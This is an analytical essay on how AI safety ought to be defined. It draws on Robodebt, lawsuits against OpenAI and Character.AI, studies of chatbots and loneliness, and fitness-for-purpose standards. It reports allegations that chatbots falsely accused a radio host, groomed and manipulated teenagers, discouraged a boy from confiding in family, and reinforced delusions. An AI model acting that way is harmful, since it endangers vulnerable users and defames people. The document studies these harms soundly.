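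Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13. She earns A$26,000 in total, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. She correctly reports no income while on benefits, but averaging makes it look as if she hid A$1,000 every fortnight and has to pay back some of her benefits. Averaging works only for people with steady earnings, and people who move in and out of work are especially likely to need benefits.

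Accounts of the scheme's size differ because they count different things. The department raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to the trade publication Mortgage Business. The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each, according to The New Daily (2023). The Australian Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement with victims in 2020.

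A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, then examined the scheme. It held 303 hours of hearings with 115 witnesses and received more than 10,000 exhibits, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reprints the commission's preface. The BBC's *Robodebt* reports that the commission found at least three people had killed themselves as a result of the scheme and was "confident that these were not the only tragedies of the kind". This finding is more definite than the Horizon inquiry's statement that people "may have" killed themselves.

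Robodebt also caused societal harm. It applied the same bad method to a large group of people who depended on the state, and Commissioner Catherine Holmes wrote that it made many of them "feel like criminals". People treated like that have good reason to trust their government less. The commission's evidence describes what victims went through but does not measure how far trust fell among Australians in general.

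The government had several warnings. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that tribunals rejected income averaging in numerous individual appeals, yet the scheme continued. Osborne's *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm* reports that the deaths may have prompted reviews of the individual cases but did not lead either responsible department to review the whole scheme. De Troya and colleagues' study of Dutch welfare software describes this failure only as a hypothetical.

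The department did not run a simple test at the start. It could have applied the averaging method to a few hundred people whose fortnightly earnings it knew and counted the false debts. It also did not assess what a false debt notice might do to someone already short of money or unwell. A physical hazard check would not have prompted either step. The charity Suicide Prevention Australia objected that much of the inquiry had focused on who knew the scheme might be illegal. It wanted officials to tell ministers about risks to life as well.

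Reports of that kind might not have been enough, because a duty to report harm works only if somebody has a duty to act on the report. According to the government's statement, ministers dismissed or ignored concerns from victims, officials and legal experts for almost five years. The statement comes from the party that replaced those ministers, so it is not neutral, but the tribunal decisions and the commission's findings on the deaths support it.

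### A false accusation by ChatGPT

In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. The summary falsely stated that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of fraud and embezzlement. Walters sued ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, for defamation. In his *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, he calls the case that ChatGPT described "nonexistent".

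A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. It decided that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the summary as fact, according to the law firm Covington (2025). *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the journalist knew chatbots invent things, had seen OpenAI's disclaimers and thought the answer looked "fishy". He did not publish the accusation. The judge also found no negligence or actual malice by OpenAI, the ABA Journal reports.

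Engineers would call the false summary a hazard that caused little or no harm, so the case is weak evidence that chatbots ruin reputations. Horizon is much better evidence that software can ruin them, because courts and employers acted on its errors and treated honest people as thieves.

The ruling also depended on an unusually careful reader. An employer who asked a chatbot about a job applicant might read a similar accusation and hire someone else. The applicant would never learn why, so there would be no lawsuit and no case report. OpenAI's lawyers at Gibson Dunn credit their victory partly to the company's warnings about invented answers. Such warnings may make readers more careful, but they do not reduce the number of false accusations or show how common they are. A developer could test for false accusations by asking its chatbot about lawsuits whose contents the developer knows and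 counting how often the answers accuse the wrong person. A check for physical hazards would not include this test.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which ran the companion chatbot service Character.AI, as well as its two founders and Google. In written testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) alleged that chatbots had manipulated and sexually groomed her son. She said the company had designed the chatbots to gain children's trust and keep them engaged by replacing human relationships.

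According to the court record, as reported in *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), the defendants argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all of Garcia's claims, and that the app was not a product. Google added that it had neither made nor distributed the app.

In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in it, such as an alleged lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas it expressed. At that stage she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech. The free-speech group FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, called her analysis cursory and noted that courts had rejected similar claims against other media for decades. The European Union's Product Liability Directive leaves a similar question open.

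The ruling allowed Garcia to try to prove her allegations, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) calls the settlement a landmark for cases of AI-related harm. The plaintiffs permanently dropped the case on 15 October 2026, and the court record does not include the settlement terms. The case therefore ended without a trial finding on the cause of Sewell's death.

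Character Technologies had filed for bankruptcy protection three days earlier. Investors had once valued it at more than $1 billion (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). A company that fails may be unable to compensate people it harmed, which is a practical reason to look for harm before release.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* makes seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death.

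The family alleges that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them (Fortune, 2025). The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* adds that ChatGPT allegedly discouraged Adam from confiding in his family and kept asking follow-up questions while self-harm flags on his account rose tenfold. The Center advised the family's lawyers, so its account presents the family's side of the case.

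OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its court filing, the company said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also argued that he had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms of service, as Malik reports in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*.

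OpenAI's figure and the family's allegation about flags could both be true. If so, they show a weakness in a common safety test, which checks whether a chatbot responds to a mention of suicide by suggesting help. Adam's conversations would count as more than 100 successes on that test, but a person who read those messages together would probably see a boy in growing danger. The missing report would then be an alert about the whole pattern, sent to someone who could act on it.

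A check for physical hazards would have covered part of this case. Suicide is a death, so it falls under even the narrowest definition of safety, and testers could look for answers that encourage or assist it. But single test questions would not show a user coming to depend on a chatbot over several months, which is the route to suicide that the families describe.

In February 2026 the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) grouped Raine with 11 other suits against OpenAI. OpenAI supported the grouping and Adam's father opposed it. The suits allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions as well as suicidal thoughts, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Focal News's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that there were 33 coordinated suits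 by 1 December. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, so the stricter rules of product liability would not apply to it. Moen found that, as of 25 October 2026, no court had held any chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

The number of lawsuits is very weak evidence of how often chatbots contribute to suicide. The families' petition to the Superior Court of California cites OpenAI's claim of over 700 million weekly users in August 2025. The worldwide suicide rate is roughly nine per 100,000 people a year. If ChatGPT's users had the same rate, about 63,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect, and many would have used it shortly before their deaths. A chatbot that prevented some suicides and contributed to others could raise or lower the total, but only families alleging harm would sue. A trial could still establish what happened to one person.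 Chat logs show what the user wrote, how the chatbot responded and when the developer's systems raised an alarm, which is more detail than investigators usually have about a suicide.

US states have also sued OpenAI, beginning with Florida in June 2026 and followed by eight others on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products were safe. Most of the states' examples involve physical harm or things that can lead to it, such as encouraging delusions, but they also cite poor tax advice and damage to critical thinking. If a court accepts all of these as evidence against a claim of safety, a developer that calls its product "safe" without saying which harms it tested for will be taking a legal risk.

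### When one harm leads to another

Horizon's victims lost money first. Prosecution then ruined some victims' reputations, and illness or suicide followed. Under Robodebt, false debts led to distress and, in at least three cases, to death. The plaintiffs in the chatbot suits allege that psychological harm led to physical harm. In the Walters case, the harm stopped early because the journalist doubted what he read, whereas nobody with the power to stop the Horizon prosecutions showed similar doubt in time.

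These paths are a problem for a definition of safety that includes only some of the harms. The table applies three definitions to people like those in the cases.

| Person harmed | Physical harm only | Physical and mental health harm | The IET's four harms as well as physical harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpostmaster who repays a false £5,000 shortfall and stays well | Not counted | Not counted | The money |
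| Subpostmaster who repays the same sum and develops depression | Not counted | The depression | The money and the depression |
| Benefit recipient who kills himself after a false debt notice | The death | The death and any earlier illness | The death, any earlier illness and the money |
| Job applicant who loses an offer because of a chatbot's false accusation | Not counted | Not counted | The lost income and the damage to reputation |

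The first two subpostmasters lost the same amount to the same software error, but only one became depressed. If safety covers only physical and mental health harm, the software was unsafe only for that subpostmaster. The developer cannot know in advance which customers will become ill, so even under a definition that excludes financial harm, it would have to look for false shortfalls in every branch to prevent the depression.

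Rules like the Product Liability Directive's would produce the same odd result. The second subpostmaster could in principle claim for the depression, but neither subpostmaster could claim the £5,000.

Defenders of a narrower definition can reasonably reply that a false debt is a hazard because it can lead to illness, and that engineers already study hazards that are not harms in themselves. Habli and McDermid's preferred definition works this way. On this view, Horizon's false shortfalls were a safety problem because illness and deaths could follow, so the definition doesn't need to include financial harm.

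Treating lost money only as a hazard deals with large individual losses better than small ones. Suppose a fault in a payment app takes £200 from each of 100,000 people and never returns it. Few of them will become ill, so a safety assessor who takes this approach might accept the risk, even though the users have together lost £20 million. Albergotti would presumably say that consumer law and financial regulators should deal with this. That may be right, but the two inquiries show that existing institutions can fail too. Courts convicted subpostmasters using Horizon's figures, and tribunals rejected Robodebt's method one appeal at a time while the department continued to use it.

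The argument that some harms lead to others can also be taken too far. Almost any setback can make somebody ill, including a bank's correct refusal of a loan that the applicant could not repay. If safety assessments had to include every possible cause of distress, developers would face the unlimited task that critics of a wide definition fear. Under a more manageable rule, developers would start with errors in the system's own output, such as a false debt or a false accusation, and follow each one through the decisions that people can be expected to base on it. This rule would have covered the Horizon prosecutions and the Robodebt notices, but it would not require developers to predict how much a country's trust in its government might fall.

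## Experiments and usage data on chatbots and mental health

Each lawsuit over a chatbot and a suicide concerns one person, so the suits are weak evidence of how chatbots affect users in general. Trials, surveys and developers' usage data cover far more people, and researchers have used them to study mental health more directly than the other three harms on the IET's list. But the main trials measured loneliness, mood and attachment to the chatbot, which can be psychological harms without being mental illness. Evidence is therefore scarcest for the harm that the IET names.

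### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes a trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. Seven of the paper's eleven authors worked at the MIT Media Lab and four at OpenAI.

The researchers asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of three ways of communicating and three kinds of topic. Participants either typed, spoke to a neutral, professional voice, or spoke to a more expressive one. They either chose their own topics, got a personal prompt each day (such as what they were most grateful for), or got an impersonal one (such as how historical events shaped modern technology). Questionnaires measured loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence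 on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

Random assignment makes groups similar on average at the start, so a later difference between them probably comes from the voice or the topic. But the researchers did not assign how long people talked beyond the daily minimum. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more, even if ChatGPT had no effect on her. The table gives results from the March 2025 version of the paper. Each figure is an estimated difference in the final score, adjusted for the starting score.

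| Comparison | Assigned at random? | Loneliness | Socialising | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | Yes | −0.04 | – | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Expressive voice instead of text | Yes | −0.03 | +0.03, not significant | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics instead of free choice | Yes | +0.03 | – | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More time per day | No | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

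A dash means that the main results mention no difference.

The randomised effects on loneliness are tiny. People started with an average of 2.22 on a scale from 1 to 4, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much people differ from one another) of 0.77. A difference of 0.04 is about a twentieth of a standard deviation, and it may be due to chance. The trial compared four outcomes across two voices and two kinds of topic, and a strict correction for those 16 tests would require a p-value below about 0.003. None of the three loneliness results meets that threshold (their p-values are 0.005, 0.02 and 0.02), but the lower emotional dependence among voice users does.

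Fang and colleagues also adjusted these comparisons for time spent, which partly undoes the randomisation. People with the expressive voice talked for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for those who typed. If longer conversations make people lonelier, a voice that prolongs conversations does harm, and the adjustment removes that harm from the comparison. The advantages of voice also shrank among people who talked for longer.

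Across all nine groups, people ended the month slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Neither change is strong evidence of ChatGPT's effects, because every group used it. According to the paper, holidays or the season could explain both.

The trial's link between longer daily use and worse outcomes is only a correlation. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28, so the trial can't show what happens to people who spend whole evenings with an AI companion.

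### Taking the chatbot away

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provided the comparison that the earlier trial lacked. The researchers paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, 306 of them for two weeks and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services. About 84% of participants said they used AI most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships and personal reflection.

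Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The two-week group also saw people in person more often and felt more supported. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The researchers found no significant effect on emotional state or broader wellbeing.

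Some participants said that they had asked family or colleagues for things they would normally have asked ChatGPT for, such as recipes and work ideas. If that explains the result, ChatGPT made people a little lonelier because it was useful enough to replace some of these conversations. As with Dora, the NHS telephone assistant, checking the answers would not reveal this harm.

The trial has some weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for two weeks may have expected to feel more sociable. The two-week group could earn a bonus of $80, and the one-day group only $5.71. About 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, though an analysis that allowed for this gave similar results. The researchers also recruited only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those most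 attached to it.

Zhao and colleagues' results also cast some doubt on the MIT trial's link between daily use and loneliness. If more daily use made people lonelier, the heaviest users should have benefited most from stopping, but the benefit did not vary with self-reported daily use. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more. How long people have used ChatGPT may therefore matter more than how much they use it each day, although people who signed up early could differ in other ways.

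### Chatbots compared with people, videos and diaries

Some experiments have found benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews research in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or using a task-based assistant. The relief was temporary but comparable to that from talking to a human stranger. The same review describes a six-week study of college students in which those given a wellness-oriented companion reported better emotional and general wellbeing than those who were not.

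SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a less favourable trial led by Ruo-Ning Li at the University of British Columbia. For two weeks, nearly 300 first-semester students texted another new student, chatted with an AI companion designed to be as supportive as possible, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became measurably less lonely. However, the review of AI companions points out that these students had met briefly in person beforehand, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. A chatbot with a good memory might have done better.

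These findings don't necessarily conflict. A chatbot may help someone who would otherwise spend the evening watching videos, but harm someone who would otherwise have phoned a friend. It could also lift a person's mood briefly while they slowly lose contact with other people. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse*, an article for the app company Veisund, describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which greater use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness, and lonelier people turned to chatbots more. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) finds that sustained AI companionship predicts less human interaction and, through it, lower wellbeing. Predictive links like these are weaker evidence of cause than randomised comparisons.

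*Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) notes that the effects of AI companions vary substantially with age, attachment style and patterns of use, so a study that reports only an average can hide serious harm to some users. Suppose 95% of users become less lonely by 0.05 standard deviations and the other 5% become lonelier by one standard deviation. The average change is almost zero, but one user in 20 is much worse off, and an engineer assessing safety would care most about that group.

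### A survey of young people in 16 countries

People in the MIT trial were 40 years old on average, whereas the best-known lawsuits concern teenagers. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22, according to Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). Век's *Исследование* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, gives the sample size as 15,925.

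Of the respondents, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers say they cannot tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI, whether AI companionship changes their social lives, or whether something else explains the pattern. For example, respondents who had none of the kinds of friendship the survey asked about were especially likely to lack a trusted adult outside the family. Lacking such an adult might lead a teenager both to feel lonely and to turn to a chatbot, even if neither caused the other.

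The survey is better evidence about who uses AI companions. About 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if all of the remaining 7% had used an AI companion, roughly four in five companion users would still have had a strong friendship offline. The typical young user therefore has friends, although the few who don't could face the greatest risk. Almost half of Australians with an AI friend rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland, so a developer could not safely assume that findings from one country apply in another.

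Gallup's survey, the 12-month study and the MIT trial all link loneliness with using chatbots for companionship or using them more heavily. None of the three assigned that behaviour at random, so the same bias could affect them all, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it appears. Zhao and colleagues' trial is stronger evidence that ordinary use makes people lonelier, though the effect it found was small.

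### Simulated patients

*EmoAgent* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) used simulated patients because researchers could not ethically assign severely depressed people to talk to a hostile chatbot to see who got worse. According to the abstract, mental state deteriorated in "more than 34.4% of the simulations". The study had no human participants, so this figure is not the share of human users who got worse.

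The experiment worked as follows:

1. The language model GPT-4o played patients with depression, delusions or psychosis, three patients for each disorder. Each had a profile based on material from clinical psychologists.
2. The simulated patient completed a standard psychiatric questionnaire.
3. It then had a ten-round conversation with one of four popular characters on Character.AI. They were a demon, the Joker, a sadistic villain called Sukuna and a domineering chief executive.
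4. It completed the questionnaire again, using the conversation as a key input.

Each patient had eight conversations with each character, for a total of 96 conversations per disorder in each of two chat styles. In one style, the depression score rose in 33 of the 96 conversations (34.4%), the lowest of the study's six averages. For delusions, the averages were 91.7% and 94.8% in the two styles.

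These rates count any rise, even one point on a depression scale that runs from 0 to 27. Clinicians regard a rise of five points as meaningful. In the chat style with the higher depression rate, 44.8% of conversations produced some rise, but only 10.4% produced one of five points or more. The depression questionnaire asks about the previous two weeks, so a single short conversation should hardly affect an honest answer. The scores come from GPT-4o's simulation of a depressed person after such a conversation, which may or may not resemble a real patient's response. The study did not test an ordinary, friendly character, so it is unclear how much the scores would have risen with one.

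Simulated patients could still help developers compare two versions of a chatbot before release. Qiu and colleagues built a filter called EmoGuard, which monitors conversations and advises the character on how to respond. With the chief executive character, it reduced the share of depression scores that rose by five points or more from 9.4% to zero. But elsewhere the paper gives the unfiltered rate for the same character and style as 29.2%, which suggests that the method is not very precise. Simulated patients need to be compared with real ones, as engineers have compared crash-test dummies with injured people, and Qiu and colleagues call for real-world validation.

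### OpenAI's weekly counts

Developers can also look for signs of distress in real conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, gives these estimates:

| Sign in the conversation | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15%, explicit signs only | 0.05%, including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts |
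| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Of the 700 million weekly users OpenAI claimed that August, 0.15% is over a million people and 0.07% is about 490,000. The categories overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. The weekly figures also don't measure how many people show these signs over a year. For suicidal planning, the annual share could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the same people showed signs every week, to 7.8%, if different people did each week.

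To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of worrying conversations, asked clinicians to review the definitions and searched real traffic for matches. It calls the results initial and warns that they may change materially as its methods improve.

Like the number of lawsuits, the counts don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, because people whose distress has other causes also use it. As an invented example, suppose that 1% of users go through a suicidal crisis each year and that each crisis lasts eight weeks. About 0.15% of users would then be in crisis in any given week. If they all mentioned it to ChatGPT, that would account for OpenAI's figure even if the chatbot had no effect on its users.

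Emotional attachment to ChatGPT is a partial exception, since nobody can become attached to it without using it. But attachment is not always harmful, and OpenAI's definition tries to separate healthy use from attachment that comes at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. A chat log contains only what the user chose to write about these parts of their life, so the detector could miss a user who has stopped seeing friends and never mentions it.

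### Why most alarms could be false

Rare conditions are hard to count even with a good detector. Sensitivity is the share of affected people a detector flags, and specificity is the share of unaffected people it does not flag. Suppose 0.15% of a million users are affected, and a hypothetical detector has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

| | Affected | Not affected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
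| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 11,335 flagged users, 1,350, or about 12%, are true cases. The detector wrongly flags only 1% of unaffected users, but there are so many of them that most flags are false.

A developer that simply counted flags would report 1.13%, more than seven times the true figure. If it knows the detector's accuracy, it can correct the count:

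true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

The false-alarm rate is 100% minus the specificity, or 1% here. The formula gives (1.1335% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%), which is 0.15%. But an error of a tenth of a percentage point in the specificity can nearly double the estimate or cut it by about three-quarters. If the developer wrongly believes that the specificity is 99.1%, it will get 0.26%, and if it believes 98.9%, it will get 0.04%.

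OpenAI acknowledges this problem and compares it to testing for a rare disease, but it does not publish its detector's sensitivity or specificity. If 0.15% is the share of users the detector flagged, its specificity must be at least about 99.85%, since otherwise false positives alone would exceed 0.15%. Even at 99.9%, about two-thirds of the flags would be false positives. OpenAI may have corrected its figure for them, but outsiders can't check whether it did.

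The harm from a false alarm depends on the response to it. Showing a helpline number to 9,985 people who don't need it does little harm, while contacting their parents or the police could do a great deal. A second, equally accurate check on everyone flagged would leave 1,215 true cases and about 100 false ones, so 92% of the remaining alarms would be correct. However, the two checks together would miss 285 of the 1,500 people affected. These figures also assume that the checks make unrelated mistakes, but both might wrongly flag a novelist writing dialogue for a suicidal character.

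### What a developer could measure

It would be reasonable to ask a developer that publishes such counts to include the detector's estimated error rates, and to keep its definitions stable enough for readers to compare one year with the next. Estimating those rates is slow and intrusive, because reviewers in the example would have to read the conversations of 10,000 unflagged users to find one or two missed cases. They could find more by concentrating on users who almost triggered the detector. Reviewers also disagree with one another. For example, when OpenAI asked clinicians whether particular responses from its models were desirable, the clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

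Better counts would still not identify the cause, but developers can run experiments that outsiders cannot. When a company updates its chatbot, it could give the new version to a random half of its users for a few weeks and compare how often users in each half show signs of crisis. The detector would make similar mistakes in both halves, so the difference would be more trustworthy than either count. This would show whether one version is worse than the other, but not whether people would be better off without a chatbot. Even with a perfect detector, a company would need about 235,000 users in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.15% to 0.12% in the share of users showing signs of crisis. That is feasible for OpenAI but not for a start-up with 5,000 users.

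To measure slower effects such as loneliness, a large developer could invite a sample of users to complete standard questionnaires over a year, and pay some of them to stop using the chatbot for part of that time. The developer should report results for the worst-affected users as well as the average, and separately for young people and long-term users. Participation would be voluntary, so the most troubled users might not take part.

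Most developers will find it easier to test the chatbot's answers. OpenAI says its October 2025 update reduced responses that fell short of its own guidelines by 65% to 80%, depending on the subject. This is evidence about a hazard rather than harm to users. The results of OpenAI's pre-release tests also need careful interpretation, because its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says that the tests are deliberately difficult and that their error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Tests like these and a record of users' complaints may be all that a standard could fairly require of a small company.

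## Proposals for reporting fitness for purpose before release

Trials and usage data are of little use to a buyer or a regulator unless the developer reports them in a form that outsiders can check. The IET wants standards for such reports but has not said what a report should contain. Developers could combine several existing methods that each cover part of what is needed.

### Products that do not work

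Raji, Kumar and colleagues made the same complaint before the IET did, in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022). They argued that many AI systems in use fail at their tasks, and that scholars and policymakers overlook this because they assume the systems work. From a public database of more than 800 cases, they selected 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which the reported harm came from a failure of the technology itself. They also described MIDAS, an algorithm that falsely flagged more than 20,000 people in Michigan for unemployment benefit fraud. One of those people, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

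Raji and colleagues sorted the failures into four groups:

- impossible tasks, such as inferring from someone's face whether they are a criminal
- engineering failures, such as poor design or missing safety features
- failures after release, such as when real inputs differ from the test data
- communication failures, in which the seller overstates what the product can do

The cases can't show how often AI products fail, because the database collects only incidents and controversies, but they do suggest that a reporting standard needs to define fitness carefully. Raji and colleagues found a problem with each obvious definition. "Fitness for a product's intended use" is incomplete because some intended uses are impossible. Meeting the seller's claims isn't enough either, since the seller may promise too little to solve the buyer's problem. Meeting everyone's expectations is too broad, because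 it includes every ethical concern about the product.

They also noticed that audits of hiring tools focus on the 80% rule for comparing groups and rarely check whether the tool selects good employees. A tool that chose applicants at random would usually pass such an audit. Developers therefore have to report separately whether a product works and whether it treats groups equally.

The paper's view that worries about losing control of AI were "extremely premature" is out of date, since by 2026 Microsoft was tracking loss of control as a risk of its most capable models. But the case for checking each product remains, because a capable model can still be part of a product that does its job badly.

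### What the professional bodies have asked for

In a 2023 white paper on AI regulation, the UK government proposed that existing regulators should apply a common set of principles in their own industries. The IET's reply, *AI regulation*, recommended that the government also pay for guidance on using AI safely, which could be a British Standard or an Approved Code of Practice from the HSE. The IET noted that neither is legally binding, but thought that both would give users a robust benchmark.

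The IET also complained that most public chatbots gave only a brief, incomplete description of their limits, and asked for comprehensive guidance that users would see. It warned that people might ignore a general notice on every product that uses AI, as they ignore requests to accept cookies. It added that compliance alone shows only that people are following processes. The compliance point also applies to the IET's later proposal, because a developer could fill in every section of a fitness report about a product that doesn't work.

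BCS, the UK's chartered institute for IT, discussed the same white paper with the National Engineering Policy Centre and reported the discussion in *AI Regulation*. The participants agreed that "safety" needed a more specific meaning, and BCS concluded that people should define it for each context. Habli, one of the participants, said that nobody needed more principles and asked for practical guidance from professional bodies. Other suggestions included independent auditors, certificates for engineers and an equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. Habli was wary of certificates because having one does not always make someone competent.

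One participant said that safety measures for farm robots that work alongside people seemed to depend on what insurers would accept rather than on any objective measure. If that is typical, insurers may be among the most important readers of a fitness report. But neither BCS nor the IET's reply specifies what a developer should include in the report.

### Validation against a stated purpose

The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) is much more detailed, though it deals only with systems that protect people, assets or the environment, such as train signals and aircraft controls. Its advice falls under ten "pillars", including data, security and human factors. The pillar closest to fitness for purpose covers verification and validation. Verification means checking whether a team has built the product according to its specification, while validation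 means checking whether it has built the right product. IEC 61508 defines validation as providing objective evidence that a product meets the requirements for "a specific intended use".

A product can pass verification but fail validation because its specification is wrong. The IET gives the example of a rule that a vehicle must not pass a red light. The rule doesn't allow for broken lights or a police officer waving the car through.

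The IET's advice on validation comes down to five steps:

1. State what users need and what could go wrong before choosing the technology. Developers should not write the specification around whatever data they happen to have.
2. Describe the conditions of use, and collect data that covers them, including rare and abnormal situations.
3. Keep the test data separate from the training data, ideally by giving testing to a different team.
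4. Test the whole system, including its response to unexpected inputs and foreseeable misuse.
5. Repeat the checks before putting any change into use.

Even so, the IET does not think testing is enough. The strictest limit in IEC 61508 is about one dangerous failure in a billion hours. As a rule of thumb, a tester who sees no failures in *n* trials can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*. To show by testing alone that it meets the strictest limit, one machine would have to run for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a dangerous failure. With conventional software, engineers can also analyse the design. That is much harder with machine learning, because the system's behaviour comes from statistical patterns that people may not understand.

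The IET borrows a three-part approach from a technical report by ISO and the IEC. Developers should apply existing safety standards wherever they can. Where they can't, they should justify an equivalent principle. If they can't do that either, they should keep the AI away from anything that affects safety, for example by having a person check its decisions. The IET says there was no generally agreed view in 2024 of how much assurance is sufficient. ISO and the IEC planned to publish preliminary requirements in 2026.

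### Microsoft's rule

Microsoft wrote a fitness-for-purpose rule that covered all its AI systems, and not just safety equipment. The second version of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, from June 2022, required them to be "valid solutions for the problems they are designed to solve". A product team had to:

1. explain how the system would solve the problem in each intended use
2. describe how well each model's inputs and outputs represented what they were supposed to represent, and where the results might not apply
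3. choose measures of performance, list the types of error, and set a standard for each that the system had to meet before release
4. test the system, record the results and decide how often to test it again
5. give customers evidence that the system was fit for each intended use
6. act if the evidence for a use was missing or later turned out to be wrong

The sixth step went beyond disclosure by requiring the team to either stop advertising the unsupported use and tell current customers, fix the problem, or withdraw the system. *Microsoft's framework for building AI systems responsibly* (Microsoft, 2022) announced that the company was retiring facial recognition features that inferred people's emotions. Raji and colleagues put emotion detection among the impossible tasks, citing critics who say that it wrongly assumes people everywhere show feelings in the same way.

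The rule's main weakness is that Microsoft set its own pass marks and judged its own evidence, so even a lenient pass mark would have satisfied the rule as written.

Microsoft has since rewritten the Standard. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes separate chapters for developing and deploying AI, with core requirements for every system and extra ones for particular scenarios. The report's description of the new Standard does not mention fitness for purpose, so it is unclear whether the 2022 rule survives as such. Microsoft still follows related practices. It tests for "product malfunction" and publishes cards that explain its products' capabilities and limits. Its experts also review any use that could cause serious physical or psychological injury, affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, or restrict human rights. They received more than 450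 such cases in the year to June 2026.

According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), the risks of AI agents can change after release because agents keep memories, use tools and interact with other systems. This is a reason to rely less on checks before release, since a fitness report on an agent may go out of date quickly.

### Impact assessments and hidden risks

Validation and Microsoft's rule can detect any of the IET's four harms when a product causes it by failing at its task, as with a false debt. They are less likely to detect harm from a product that works, such as the loneliness that may follow when ChatGPT replaces conversations with colleagues. An impact assessment is better suited to detecting such harm because it begins with the people the product may affect.

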